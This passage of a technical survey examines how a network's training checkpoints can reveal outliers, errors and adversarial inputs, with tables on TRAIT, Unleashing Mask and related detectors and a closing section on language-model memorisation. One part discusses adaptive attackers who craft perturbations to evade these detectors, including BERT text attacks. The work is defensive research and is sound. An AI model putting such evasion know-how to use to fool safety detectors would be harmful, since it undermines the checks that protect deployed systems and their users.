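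There is also some doubt about whether outliers score higher or lower than clean inputs. For one of their measures, Agarwal and colleagues multiply the scores by −1 when they treat the outliers as the class to detect. Taken literally, this means that corrupted digits had less gradient variance than clean ones, though we would expect a measure of difficulty to be higher for corrupted digits.

### Difficult or foreign?

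Take the classifier of apes and bears again, with ten checkpoints and weights of (t/10)². The table gives made-up disagreements for four inputs.

| Input | Checkpoints that disagree with the final prediction | Score | Foreign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bear | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Bear of a rare breed | 3, 7, 9 | 1.39 | no |
| Meerkat | 4, 6, 9 | 1.33 | yes |
| House number | 1 | 0.01 | yes |

With a threshold of 1, the system rejects both the meerkat and the rare bear but accepts the house number as an ape or a bear. No threshold separates the foreign inputs from the legitimate ones. There are four ways to pair a foreign input with a legitimate one. The foreign input scores higher in one pair and ties in another, so the AUROC is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

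Cases like the house number are quite plausible. A kite against a blue sky might well be classified as "aeroplane" early and consistently, as Baldock and colleagues' birds were. The linear approximation of training gives a more extreme case. If an input is so unusual that its kernel values with the training examples are all zero, training doesn't change its output or its predicted class. The most unusual input therefore gets the best possible disagreement score, zero. A score based on the size of the logits could flag such an input, because its logits never grow.

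In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) directly measured how much 21 detectors that use only the finished network confuse difficult inputs with foreign ones. They split the normal test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, then computed how well each detector separated each group from outliers. The table shows AUROCs for three of the detectors, averaged over 56 networks trained on ImageNet.

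| Detector | Correct vs. wrong predictions | Correct predictions vs. outliers | Wrong predictions vs. outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN (distance to similar training images) | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM (statistics from many layers) | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The softmax value is the best of the three at finding errors and the worst at telling errors from outliers. GRAM can't find errors at all, but it detects outliers equally well whether the network got the normal image right or wrong. The usual AUROC hides this difference because it is an average of the last two columns, weighted by how many normal images the network gets right and wrong. For a network with 76% accuracy, the softmax value's usual AUROC would be 0.76 × 0.907 + 0.24 × 0.677 = 0.85, even though its AUROC for telling errors from outliers is only 0.677.

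None of the 21 detectors uses checkpoints. But the disagreement score found errors on CIFAR-100 at least as well as the softmax value did, so it probably has a similar weakness. Splitting the normal images as Krumpl and colleagues did would be a simple test of this.

Good outlier detectors can also be poor at finding errors. In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues used three well-known detectors to decide when a network should abstain on ordinary CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, and the disagreement score did much better than all three. Abstaining may be useful both for inputs near the decision boundary and for outliers, but Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues point out in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that researchers have mostly studied these as separate problems.

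### Detection can peak before training ends

Training history can also help in choosing a single network for detection. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, treated each checkpoint as if it were the finished network and measured how well its outputs revealed outliers. They mainly used the energy score, which depends on all the logits:

energy score = ln Σₖ exp(sₖ)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0 the score is 2.41, and for logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 it is 1.20. A low score suggests an outlier. The score is evaluated by FPR95, the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

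For a network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on three sets of outliers improved until about epoch 60 and then got worse. The loss on the normal test images was still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. An earlier checkpoint also detected outliers better than the last one with other learning-rate schedules, with other network designs and on CIFAR-100.

Between epochs 60 and 100, the network became more confident on both normal images and outliers, and its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more. The training images that it still misclassified at epoch 60 were close to the decision boundary and tended to look atypical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning these images harms outlier detection. Timing alone can't establish this, since much else changes late in training, including the overall size of the logits. To test the idea more directly, Zhu and colleagues tuned the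 network separately on typical and atypical images, and concluded that continuing to train on the atypical ones can impair detection.

If they are right, their claim conflicts with Feldman's argument that networks need to memorise rare examples to classify similar new ones. The training that teaches a network to accept a rare breed of bear may also make it more confident about a meerkat.

### Making a network forget its atypical examples

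Picking the best checkpoint directly requires outliers to test on, and the right ones are rarely available in advance. It also requires saved checkpoints. Unleashing Mask instead tries to move a finished network back to roughly the right stage using only its normal training data:

1. Switch off a small random share of the weights in every layer, about 0.5% to 3%. The damaged network mostly still gets typical images right but starts to misclassify atypical ones.
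2. Measure the damaged network's average loss on the training data. This is the target, ℓ̂.
3. Return to the undamaged network and fine-tune it so that its own loss ℓ moves towards the target, by minimising |ℓ − ℓ̂| + ℓ̂.

The last term is a constant and doesn't affect the updates. If the target is 0.10 and the finished network's loss is 0.01, the updates raise the loss. Once the loss goes above 0.10, the updates lower it again. The loss on atypical images rises most easily, so the network forgets these images first, without anyone having to identify them one by one.

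Fine-tuning this way can damage the classifier. A second version of the method, UMAP, keeps the weights unchanged and learns which to switch off for detection. The system can then use the original network to classify and the reduced one to detect outliers.

The table compares both versions with the plain energy score and with outlier exposure, which fine-tunes the network on outliers so that it gives them low confidence.

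| Normal data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score | 42.7% | 0.921 |
| | With Unleashing Mask | 33.3% | 0.937 |
| | With UMAP | 30.7% | 0.940 |
| | Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score | 78.5% | 0.763 |
| | With Unleashing Mask | 74.1% | 0.762 |
| | With UMAP | 72.2% | 0.756 |
| | Outlier exposure | 34.7% | 0.906 |

On CIFAR-10, 427 of 1,000 outliers got past the plain energy score, but only 307 got past the version with UMAP. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improved but AUROC didn't, so the method helped at one threshold without ranking the inputs better overall. Unleashing Mask also cut the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 74.9% to 64.6%, as we might expect if the forgotten images were useful. UMAP avoids that loss. Outlier exposure did far better than either version on both datasets, so if a developer has a varied collection of outliers,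 fine-tuning on them seems to help much more than going back to an earlier stage of training.

The gains also depended on the type of outlier. For the CIFAR-10 network, Unleashing Mask lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% on pictures of textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, whose images look much like CIFAR-10's but belong to other classes, FPR95 stayed at about 55% and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.890 to 0.883.

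### Detectors that need only the finished network

A trajectory score has to be judged against detectors that store one network and run it once per input. Many of these use more than the final probabilities. Some compare the input's internal features with those of the training images, and others clip or rescale unusually strong features before computing an energy score.

How well they work depends a good deal on the network's training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same data with different recipes. Up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to detect outliers better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. This resembles the peak that Zhu and colleagues found within single training runs, but the decline is weak and may have other causes. Krumpl and colleagues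 link the decline to recipes that blend training images or soften their labels, which squeeze the network's features together so that normal images and outliers overlap more.

The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of detector and training recipe accounted for another 21%, more than either alone. Several detectors worked best or nearly best with the standard recipe, probably the one their developers used. Distance-based detectors and those that use statistics from many layers were more stable. A trajectory score might be especially sensitive to the recipe, because the recipe shapes every checkpoint as well as the final network. A score that works with one training schedule therefore needs checking with others.

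*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "trajectory", but for an input's path through the layers of a trained network. The method learns from normal data how features usually change from one layer to the next. It then adds up its prediction errors for a new input and combines the total with an existing detector's score.

They explain where the extra information would have to be with an identity that applies equally well to checkpoints. Let E be the final output and R the earlier steps, and let P and Q be their joint distributions for normal inputs and outliers. Then

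D(P_{R,E} ‖ Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E ‖ Q_E) + average over E of D(P_{R|E} ‖ Q_{R|E})

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The first term on the right is the difference visible in the final output. The second is the difference that the earlier steps add among inputs with the same final output. The second term can't be negative, but it can be zero. Even when it is positive, a particular score may not detect it.

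Experiments with layers suggest that some of this information is usable. De la Jara and colleagues tested 38 pretrained networks on several benchmarks, excluding cases where detection was already nearly perfect. Adding the layer score to Mahalanobis++, a strong distance-based detector, lowered FPR95 in 131 of the remaining 152 comparisons, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The gain was only 2.7 points for a detector that already combines several layers. Gains were largest for outliers that looked very different from the training data, and most exceptions involved the ImageNet outliers closest to the normal classes. The layer score needs no checkpoints, so a checkpoint score would have to improve on this combination to justify its extra storage and computation.

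## Can a trajectory reveal an adversarial perturbation?

An attacker usually computes the perturbation to an image from the finished network. Earlier checkpoints have different parameters, so they may still assign the altered image its original class. The altered image's trajectory then contains a change of class that the unaltered image's trajectory lacks. Two detectors based on training history have done well against standard attacks. There is much less evidence on how they handle difficult but legitimate inputs, or attackers who know about the detector.

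### Why earlier checkpoints may not share the error

A linear network with one fast and one slow feature shows how this can happen. As before, the final weights are 1 and 2, and the second weight grows much more slowly (λ is 0.5 for the first and 0.95 for the second). An ordinary input has the values +1 and −0.3, so its final weighted sum is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the network classifies it as positive. An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and −0.5. The final sum becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the predicted class flips.

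| Training step | Sum for the original input | Sum for the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | −0.19 |

The perturbation lowers the final sum by 0.6 but the sum at step 10 by only 0.36, because the slow weight is still small then. Checkpoints up to step 31 therefore give the altered input its original class, and later ones misclassify it, as the final network does.

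A larger perturbation can leave less evidence in the trajectory. If the attacker can change each value by 0.5, the altered input is (0.5, −0.8), and its predicted class changes at step 8 instead of step 32. Adversarial examples also often fool networks other than the one they were made for, so we should expect late checkpoints to make the same mistake as the final network.

The trace isn't unique to attacks either. A legitimate input with the values 0.8 and −0.5 has exactly the same trajectory as the altered one. A detector can work only if such trajectories are rare among legitimate inputs.

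### The disagreement score on attacked images

The disagreement score adds up a network's departures from its final prediction during training and gives late ones more weight. Rabanser and colleagues tested it on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, which they made with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes an image in many small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. Their attack used only the final network. Attacked and ordinary test images had different score distributions, and a threshold on the score could separate them.

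The ordinary images were the standard test sets, which include images that the network gets wrong, so the test is more realistic than one that uses only correctly classified images. But the test covers only one attack, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. Rabanser and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, as they do for outliers, and leave to future work whether the method can reliably detect the many forms of adversarial example.

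### How TRAIT works

Gao and colleagues designed a detector specifically for adversarial examples, called TRAIT, and tested it much more widely. It uses the synthetic loss, which compares each checkpoint's output with the final network's output instead of the true label. For classifiers, they compute it from all the softmax values:

Lₖ(x) = −Σ_c p_K(c) ln pₖ(c)

Here pₖ(c) is the probability that checkpoint k assigns to class c, and K is the final checkpoint. For the image in the eight-epoch table, the first seven checkpoints have synthetic losses of 1.19, 0.63, 1.19, 0.49, 0.32, 0.92 and 0.28. When the final network is as confident as it is here, the losses are close to those from the simpler version, which uses only the predicted class. In regression, the final network's prediction replaces the true value.

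Detection would be much easier if the true labels were available. Gao and colleagues plotted the true losses of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images over about 100 checkpoints, and the two groups differed clearly. The final network gives an adversarial image's true class a low probability, so its true loss is high at the end. The synthetic loss treats an adversarial image's wrong class as correct, so it falls towards the end for both groups. With synthetic losses, the groups overlapped, severely so on STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They still differed somewhat in the size of their losses and in how the losses fluctuated.

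TRAIT tries to bring out these differences. The developer prepares it as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch.
2. Choose about 1,000 validation inputs that the final network classifies correctly, and compute their synthetic losses at every earlier checkpoint.
3. Train an autoencoder on these loss sequences. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, the embedding, and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. This one uses LSTM layers, which read a sequence item by item and keep a memory of earlier items. Compression should remove some of the noise.
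4. Apply a Fourier transform to each embedding.
5. Fit a one-class detector, Deep SVDD, to the results. It trains a small network that maps the clean inputs close to a central point, and flags anything too far from that point. The developer chooses in advance what share of clean inputs may fall outside the boundary, for example 1%.

A new input goes through all the checkpoints, the compressing half of the autoencoder, the Fourier transform and the detector. None of these steps requires adversarial examples or changes the original network.

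The Fourier transform describes a sequence by the strength of its slow and fast fluctuations. The losses 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and the losses 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 have the same average. The fastest fluctuation has a strength of 1.6 in the first sequence and zero in the second, while the slower one has a strength of zero in the first and 1.13 in the second. A detector can therefore use the transform to distinguish an input whose loss jumps up and down from one whose loss drops once.

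### Detection rates on images

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on STL10, and attacked them in seven ways. FGSM changes the image in a single step, while BIM and PGD take many. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for a perturbation just large enough to change the network's prediction, and JSMA changes only a few pixels. The Boundary attack doesn't use the network's parameters. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

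The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that TRAIT caught with a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | STL10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 98.31 | 99.01 | 98.16 |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 99.75 | 99.35 | 99.23 |
| BIM, ε = 8/255 | 97.94 | 98.61 | 97.88 |
| BIM, ε = 16/255 | 97.95 | 98.43 | 97.21 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 97.45 | 98.79 | 97.46 |
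| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 96.44 | 98.28 | 96.26 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.76 | 99.64 | 99.42 |
| DeepFool | 99.59 | 99.31 | 99.46 |
| JSMA | 99.56 | 99.64 | 99.62 |
| Boundary | 99.73 | 99.15 | 98.09 |

These detection rates are high for such a low false rejection rate, but the rates for PGD with ε = 16/255 on the two ResNet18 networks are below the 97% minimum stated in the paper's abstract.

Larger perturbations made FGSM easier to detect but PGD slightly harder, on all three networks. The linear example suggests that an attack that takes many steps, such as PGD, can use a larger perturbation to push an image further into the wrong class, so more of the checkpoints agree with the final network. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop soon after the prediction flips, and TRAIT detected more than 99% of their images. This explanation is only a guess, since the attacks differ in other ways too.

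The Boundary attack is slow, so Gao and colleagues ran it on only 200 images per network. One miss among 200 would lower the detection rate to 99.5%, so the reported 99.73% can't come from a single test on that many images. It may be an average over several runs.

The number of classes had little effect on detection. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 20 to 100 classes, TRAIT detected more than 98% of FGSM and BIM examples. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it detected 96.60% of FGSM examples and 96.15% of BIM examples, using only the first 30 of 200 checkpoints.

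### Sound, text and predicted numbers

The method also works outside image classification because every supervised network has a loss. The results below are again for a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Task | Network | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | AudioNet | six | over 97% |
| Transcribing speech | DeepSpeech 2 | SMACK | 95.74% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | BERT | four | over 97% |
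| Forecasting temperature | Bayesian LSTM | FGSM | 96.47% |
| Forecasting temperature | Bayesian LSTM | BIM | 95.46% |
| Estimating age from a photograph | ResNeXt50 | four | at least 96% |

The text results are notable because Gao and colleagues trained BERT for only ten epochs, so each review has just nine synthetic losses. In another test, they adapted RoBERTa, a similar language model, to the same task by training a small set of added parameters. Saving those parameters after each of ten epochs added only about 5.3% to the model's storage, and TRAIT detected 98.55% of the examples from one attack and 98.24% from another.

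The speech result is harder to interpret. The SMACK attack uses a generative model to change the rhythm and intonation of a recording. Gao and colleagues trained DeepSpeech 2 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, but made the adversarial clips from a different collection, Common Voice. If they fitted the detector to clean LibriSpeech recordings, some of its success may come from detecting the difference between the collections.

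The regression tests are a useful check because the model predicts a number, so an attack can't change a predicted class. In the age test, the attacks could move the estimate by at most four years from the original photograph's, yet TRAIT detected nearly all of them. The temperature data are much more limited, with 365 validation records and 100 test records.

### Which steps matter

To find out what each part of TRAIT contributes, Gao and colleagues removed the autoencoder, the Fourier transform or both. They tested each version on 2,000 BIM examples from CIFAR-10.

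| Version | Detected at a 1% false rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 97.94% |
| Without the autoencoder | 87.43% |
| Without the Fourier transform | 43.20% |
| Without either | 9.32% |

Flagging inputs at random would catch 1%, so the raw synthetic losses contain some usable information, but this detector gets little from them. Most of the improvement comes from the Fourier transform.

The size of that improvement is surprising, because a complete Fourier transform preserves the distances between inputs apart from a common scale factor, so it can't separate two groups that were mixed together before. The improvement may come from keeping only the strengths of the fluctuations and discarding their timing, which would change the distances.

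Gao and colleagues justify the transform by comparing the losses to a signal that varies over time. That makes sense for the version without the autoencoder, which transforms the losses directly. The complete version transforms the embedding instead, and the numbers in an embedding don't correspond to successive epochs, so the frequencies have no clear meaning. The complete version still works better in this test. Testing the transform with other one-class detectors would show whether it is generally useful or mainly suits Deep SVDD.

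The choice of loss matters less. Replacing the single loss with all ten softmax values from each checkpoint raised detection of FGSM examples on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 from 98.31% to 99.40%. Gao and colleagues prefer the loss because it is always one number per checkpoint, while a face recognition system with 10,000 identities would produce 10,000 softmax values. Comparing each checkpoint with the next one instead of the final network lowered detection of FGSM examples on VGG16 only from 99.01% to 98.57%.

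### Early or late checkpoints?

Gao and colleagues found that clean and adversarial images differed most noticeably early in training, so they tested TRAIT with only the first few checkpoints and the final network. These are the detection rates for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 at a 1% false rejection rate, with ε = 8/255.

| Checkpoints used | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 95.88% | 95.07% |
| First 20 | 96.11% | 95.18% |
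| First 30 | 96.42% | 95.80% |
| All 104 | 98.31% | 97.45% |

Using ten checkpoints instead of 105 cuts storage by about 90%. It also cuts computation, since one VGG16 prediction takes 0.47 milliseconds and TRAIT's other steps add only about 0.13. Gao and colleagues put the added delay at 28.5%, assuming that all the checkpoints run in parallel. If they ran one after another, 105 checkpoints would take about 49 milliseconds, while ten checkpoints and the final network would take about 5. However, with ten checkpoints, the share of adversarial examples that go undetected roughly doubles, from 1.69% to 4.12% for FGSM and from 2.55% to 4.93% for PGD.

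The disagreement score instead gives the most weight to late checkpoints. The two results conflict less than they seem to. In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the score no longer matched the best methods for abstaining on likely errors when it used only the last half of training or less. So early disagreements are useful there too, though they deserve less weight. Gao and colleagues showed that early checkpoints are nearly enough for TRAIT, but they didn't test it on an equal number of late ones.

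The methods also differ in purpose, and the disagreement score was designed to find the network's own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that checkpoints disagree with the final prediction mostly early in training for correctly classified images, while the predicted class of misclassified images keeps changing until close to the end. An early disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an ordinary error. For an adversarial example, however, the disagreement can come mostly early even though the final prediction is wrong, because the late checkpoints resemble the network the attacker targeted and make the same mistake.

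Suppose the linear example has 200 checkpoints, one per step, and checkpoint t has weight (t/200)². The altered input disagrees with the final prediction at the first 31 checkpoints, so it scores 0.26. A legitimate input that disagrees only at checkpoint 190 scores 0.90, so it ranks as more suspicious than the altered input. With equal weights of 1, the altered input would score 31 and the legitimate one 1.

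TRAIT also doesn't penalize an input for early disagreement, because it checks whether the whole loss sequence resembles those of clean inputs, which may themselves have high losses at the start. Early losses vary a lot, so inputs can differ in both the size and the pattern of these losses. Late in training, most losses are close to zero, so a method that uses losses has less information than one that detects a rare change of class.

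If this explanation is right, the disagreement score should detect attacks better with a smaller k, which gives early checkpoints more weight, and TRAIT should do worse with ten late checkpoints than with ten early ones. Both predictions would be easy to test with saved checkpoints.

### False alarms on difficult inputs

Gao and colleagues left misclassified inputs out of TRAIT's clean set to reduce noise, but users of a deployed system can't do that, because they don't know which predictions are wrong. The 1% false rejection rate therefore applies only to clean inputs that the final network classifies correctly.

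Misclassified inputs probably cause more false alarms, since their predictions tend to be less stable during training. Suppose TRAIT flags 1% of the legitimate images that the network classifies correctly and 30% of those it misclassifies. The 30% is made up, but the networks' accuracies are known.

| Network | Accuracy | False rejection rate over all legitimate images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.03% | 0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 30% = 2.7% |
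| STL10, ResNet18 | 76.89% | 0.77 × 1% + 0.23 × 30% = 7.7% |

Rejecting a misclassified or out-of-distribution input may be the right decision, but the rejection is a false alarm if the operator takes it to mean that someone is attacking the system. TRAIT has no examples of attacks to compare an input with, so an alarm means only that the input's history differs from the histories of typical, correctly classified inputs.

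The threshold is also uncertain. With 1,000 clean inputs, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the ten most unusual. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0.4% to 1.6%. This assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the clean ones.

### Most alarms may be false

As the earlier example with 110 alarms showed, most alarms can be false even at a false rejection rate of 1%. In general, let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and r the false rejection rate. Then

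share of flagged inputs that are adversarial = dπ / (dπ + r(1 − π))

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that the detector flags 98% of adversarial inputs and 1% of legitimate ones. Among a million inputs, it flags 980 of the 1,000 adversarial inputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only 980 of the 10,970 flagged inputs, or about 9%, are adversarial.

| False rejection rate | Legitimate inputs flagged | Adversarial inputs flagged | Adversarial share of all alarms |
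|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 980 | 49.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 980 | 8.9% |
| 2.7% | 26,973 | 980 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 980 | 1.9% |

Even if the detector caught every adversarial input, the share of alarms that are genuine at a 1% false rejection rate would rise only from 8.9% to 9.1%. The false alarm rate and the frequency of attacks matter far more. If one input in 20 were adversarial, as might happen during a sustained attack, about 84% of the alarms would be genuine.

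Whether a 9% share is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Many false alarms could be acceptable if a face recognition system only asks the person to take another photograph, but they would be much harder to justify if it locked the person's account each time.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In the main tests, the attacker knows everything about the final network but has no access to the earlier checkpoints and doesn't try to evade TRAIT. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, is a much harder test. Many older detectors did well against standard attacks but were weaker against adaptive ones. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem both for detectors that transform the input and check how the prediction changes, and for those that look for unusual statistics inside the network.

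Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 against an adaptive attacker who had all of the defender's checkpoints. Under the strictest setting, the attack made the trajectories of clean and adversarial images look almost identical on a plot, but only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, compared with 76% under a looser setting. TRAIT caught 95.20% of the successful examples from the strictest setting, with a false rejection rate of 2.44%. When the attacker had to train substitute checkpoints instead, TRAIT caught more than 99%, with a false rejection rate of 1.4%.

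This result is encouraging, but the test is weak because it used only FGSM, which has a single step in which to fool the classifier and avoid the detector. The low success rate may therefore reflect the limits of FGSM more than the strength of TRAIT. The detection rate of 95.20% also comes from few adversarial examples, about 100 if Gao and colleagues started with 3,000 images, as in their main tests. They acknowledge that many other adaptive attacks are possible and leave them to future work.

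Keeping the checkpoints private should help, as the test with substitutes suggests, but a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy alone. The case for TRAIT would be more convincing if other researchers tested it against stronger adaptive attacks and included misclassified images among the clean inputs. Gao and colleagues say they will release their code when the paper is published, which would make such tests easier.

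### Comparing layers instead of checkpoints

Some detectors look for similar inconsistencies between the layers of the finished network. According to Yun and colleagues, earlier research found that perturbations often barely change the output of the early layers but sharply change the output of deeper ones. They assume that most of the damage happens at a few layers, where a small difference between the original and altered images suddenly becomes large.

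One of their two measures uses small networks trained on clean data to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last layer before the logits. If an attack has changed the last layer's output much more than an earlier one's, the reconstruction should fail. The score is higher when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For example, reconstruction errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 at four layers give a score of zero, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give about 0.78. The other measure checks whether small changes to the input have an unusually strong effect on the final prediction compared with their effect on earlier layers.

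Like TRAIT, these measures need only clean data, but they don't need checkpoints. They add some small networks and a few extra predictions to a single stored classifier, so they work even if the developer kept only the final version of the network. Yun and colleagues report strong results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including against adaptive attacks.

Gao and colleagues compared TRAIT with two other detectors. NIC, an older layer-based method, adds classifiers to the middle layers and checks whether their predictions are consistent. ContraNet generates an image from the predicted class and compares it with the input. At a false rejection rate of 5%, TRAIT caught 98.33% of PGD examples, NIC 96.33% and ContraNet 98.40%. TRAIT did much better than both on FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary examples. Gao and colleagues reproduced NIC and ContraNet themselves, and developers usually tune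 their own method more carefully than its rivals.

A comparison with newer layer-based detectors would be more informative, especially if it also tested the two kinds of detector together. An adversarial example might take a normal-looking path through the layers but have an unusual training trajectory, or the reverse. But if both kinds of detector miss the same examples, there is little reason to store and run the extra checkpoints.

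## What changes for language models trained in a single pass?

A large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is trained on so much text that it goes through most of it only about once, so its checkpoints are saved during a pass instead of at the ends of epochs. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, uses checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800, most of them early.

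Some language models trained in roughly a single pass see part of their data more than once. Meta's OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. Pythia is a series of models that the research group EleutherAI released with their checkpoints and training data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) puts the end of Pythia's first pass at step 95,000, about two thirds of the way through training.

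In a single pass, every passage is a held-out input until the model is trained on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this to estimate how much training on a passage changes the model's predictions for it. Passages not yet used in training serve as the control group, so the method doesn't need the extra models that the memorisation score requires. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the method treats all the passages used between two checkpoints as if the model had been trained on them at the same time.

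The outputs differ too. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers usually summarise the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the n tokens that actually follow as the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The model can also generate an answer token by token, and two checkpoints may then give the same answer in different words.

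### Memorising passages

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's most probable next token. Larger models needed fewer passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles to get 90% of its tokens right. To study forgetting, they trained a model once on some held-out text, then resumed its usual training. The share of correct predictions on that text fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models. However, this definition also counts tokens that a model would have predicted correctly without training on the text. Larger models predict more of these tokens, so the higher level doesn't prove that they remember more.

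*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter test. It counted a training passage as memorised only if a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. The paper then measured how well an early checkpoint or a smaller model predicts which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorises. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the finished model memorises, and recall is the share of its memorised passages that were predicted.

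| Predictor | Training compute, compared with the finished 12B model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

If the finished model memorises 1,000 passages, the earliest checkpoint finds 500 of them and wrongly flags about 45 others. Because it misses half, it is little help to an engineer who wants to be sure that the model won't memorise a patient's details. The 12B checkpoints had already trained on every passage in their part of the test, so half of the memorised passages became extractable only later in training. Further copies in the data may explain some of these, and the model's growing general ability may explain others. From about a tenth of the full compute upwards,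 a smaller finished model predicts better than an early checkpoint of the large one trained with the same compute. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

More recent work finds signs of memorisation earlier in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed 128 passages through Pythia's training. The finished model had memorised half of them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on the memorised passages diverged from the average loss on the others within the first 1% of training. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, a simple classifier that used only the loss at that checkpoint correctly classified 84.4% of the passages. Adding measures of how training updates affect each passage raised this to 90.6%,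 a difference of eight passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.3% and 88.3%.

These results don't overturn those of Biderman and colleagues. Half of Eichin and colleagues' passages were memorised, but such passages are rare in the full training data, so the same classifier would raise many more false alarms there. Eichin and colleagues also couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the passages on the existing list of memorised ones, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers, since one wrong token out of 32 is enough to fail the test.

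Their analysis suggests why some passages need many copies to be memorised. Updates on other data tended to undo what the model had learned about passages with more than five copies, so the model had to keep relearning them. On average, such updates had almost no effect on memorised passages with few copies. Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but dispute that they memorise faster. The two studies define memorisation so differently that both could be right.

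### Trajectories of held-out text

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed individual held-out tokens through the training of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity across checkpoints and classified about 60% of the tokens as falling, rising or flat. The rest fluctuated too much to classify. Flat tokens were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation. For some tokens, perplexity tended to rise in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10% of its training. In larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens rose and then fell, much like test error in double descent. Models of different sizes made similar predictions at the same overall perplexity.

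Xia and colleagues also generated text to which a small model assigns much higher probability than a large one. It was grammatical but often made little sense or described implausible events. Early in training, this text became more probable under models of every size. It later became less probable under the larger models, but not under the smallest. This pattern might help detect invented facts, but ordinary false statements behaved differently. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, larger models assigned higher probability to both the right and the wrong options, and accuracy improved because the gap between them widened. A statement that becomes more probable during training may therefore still be false.

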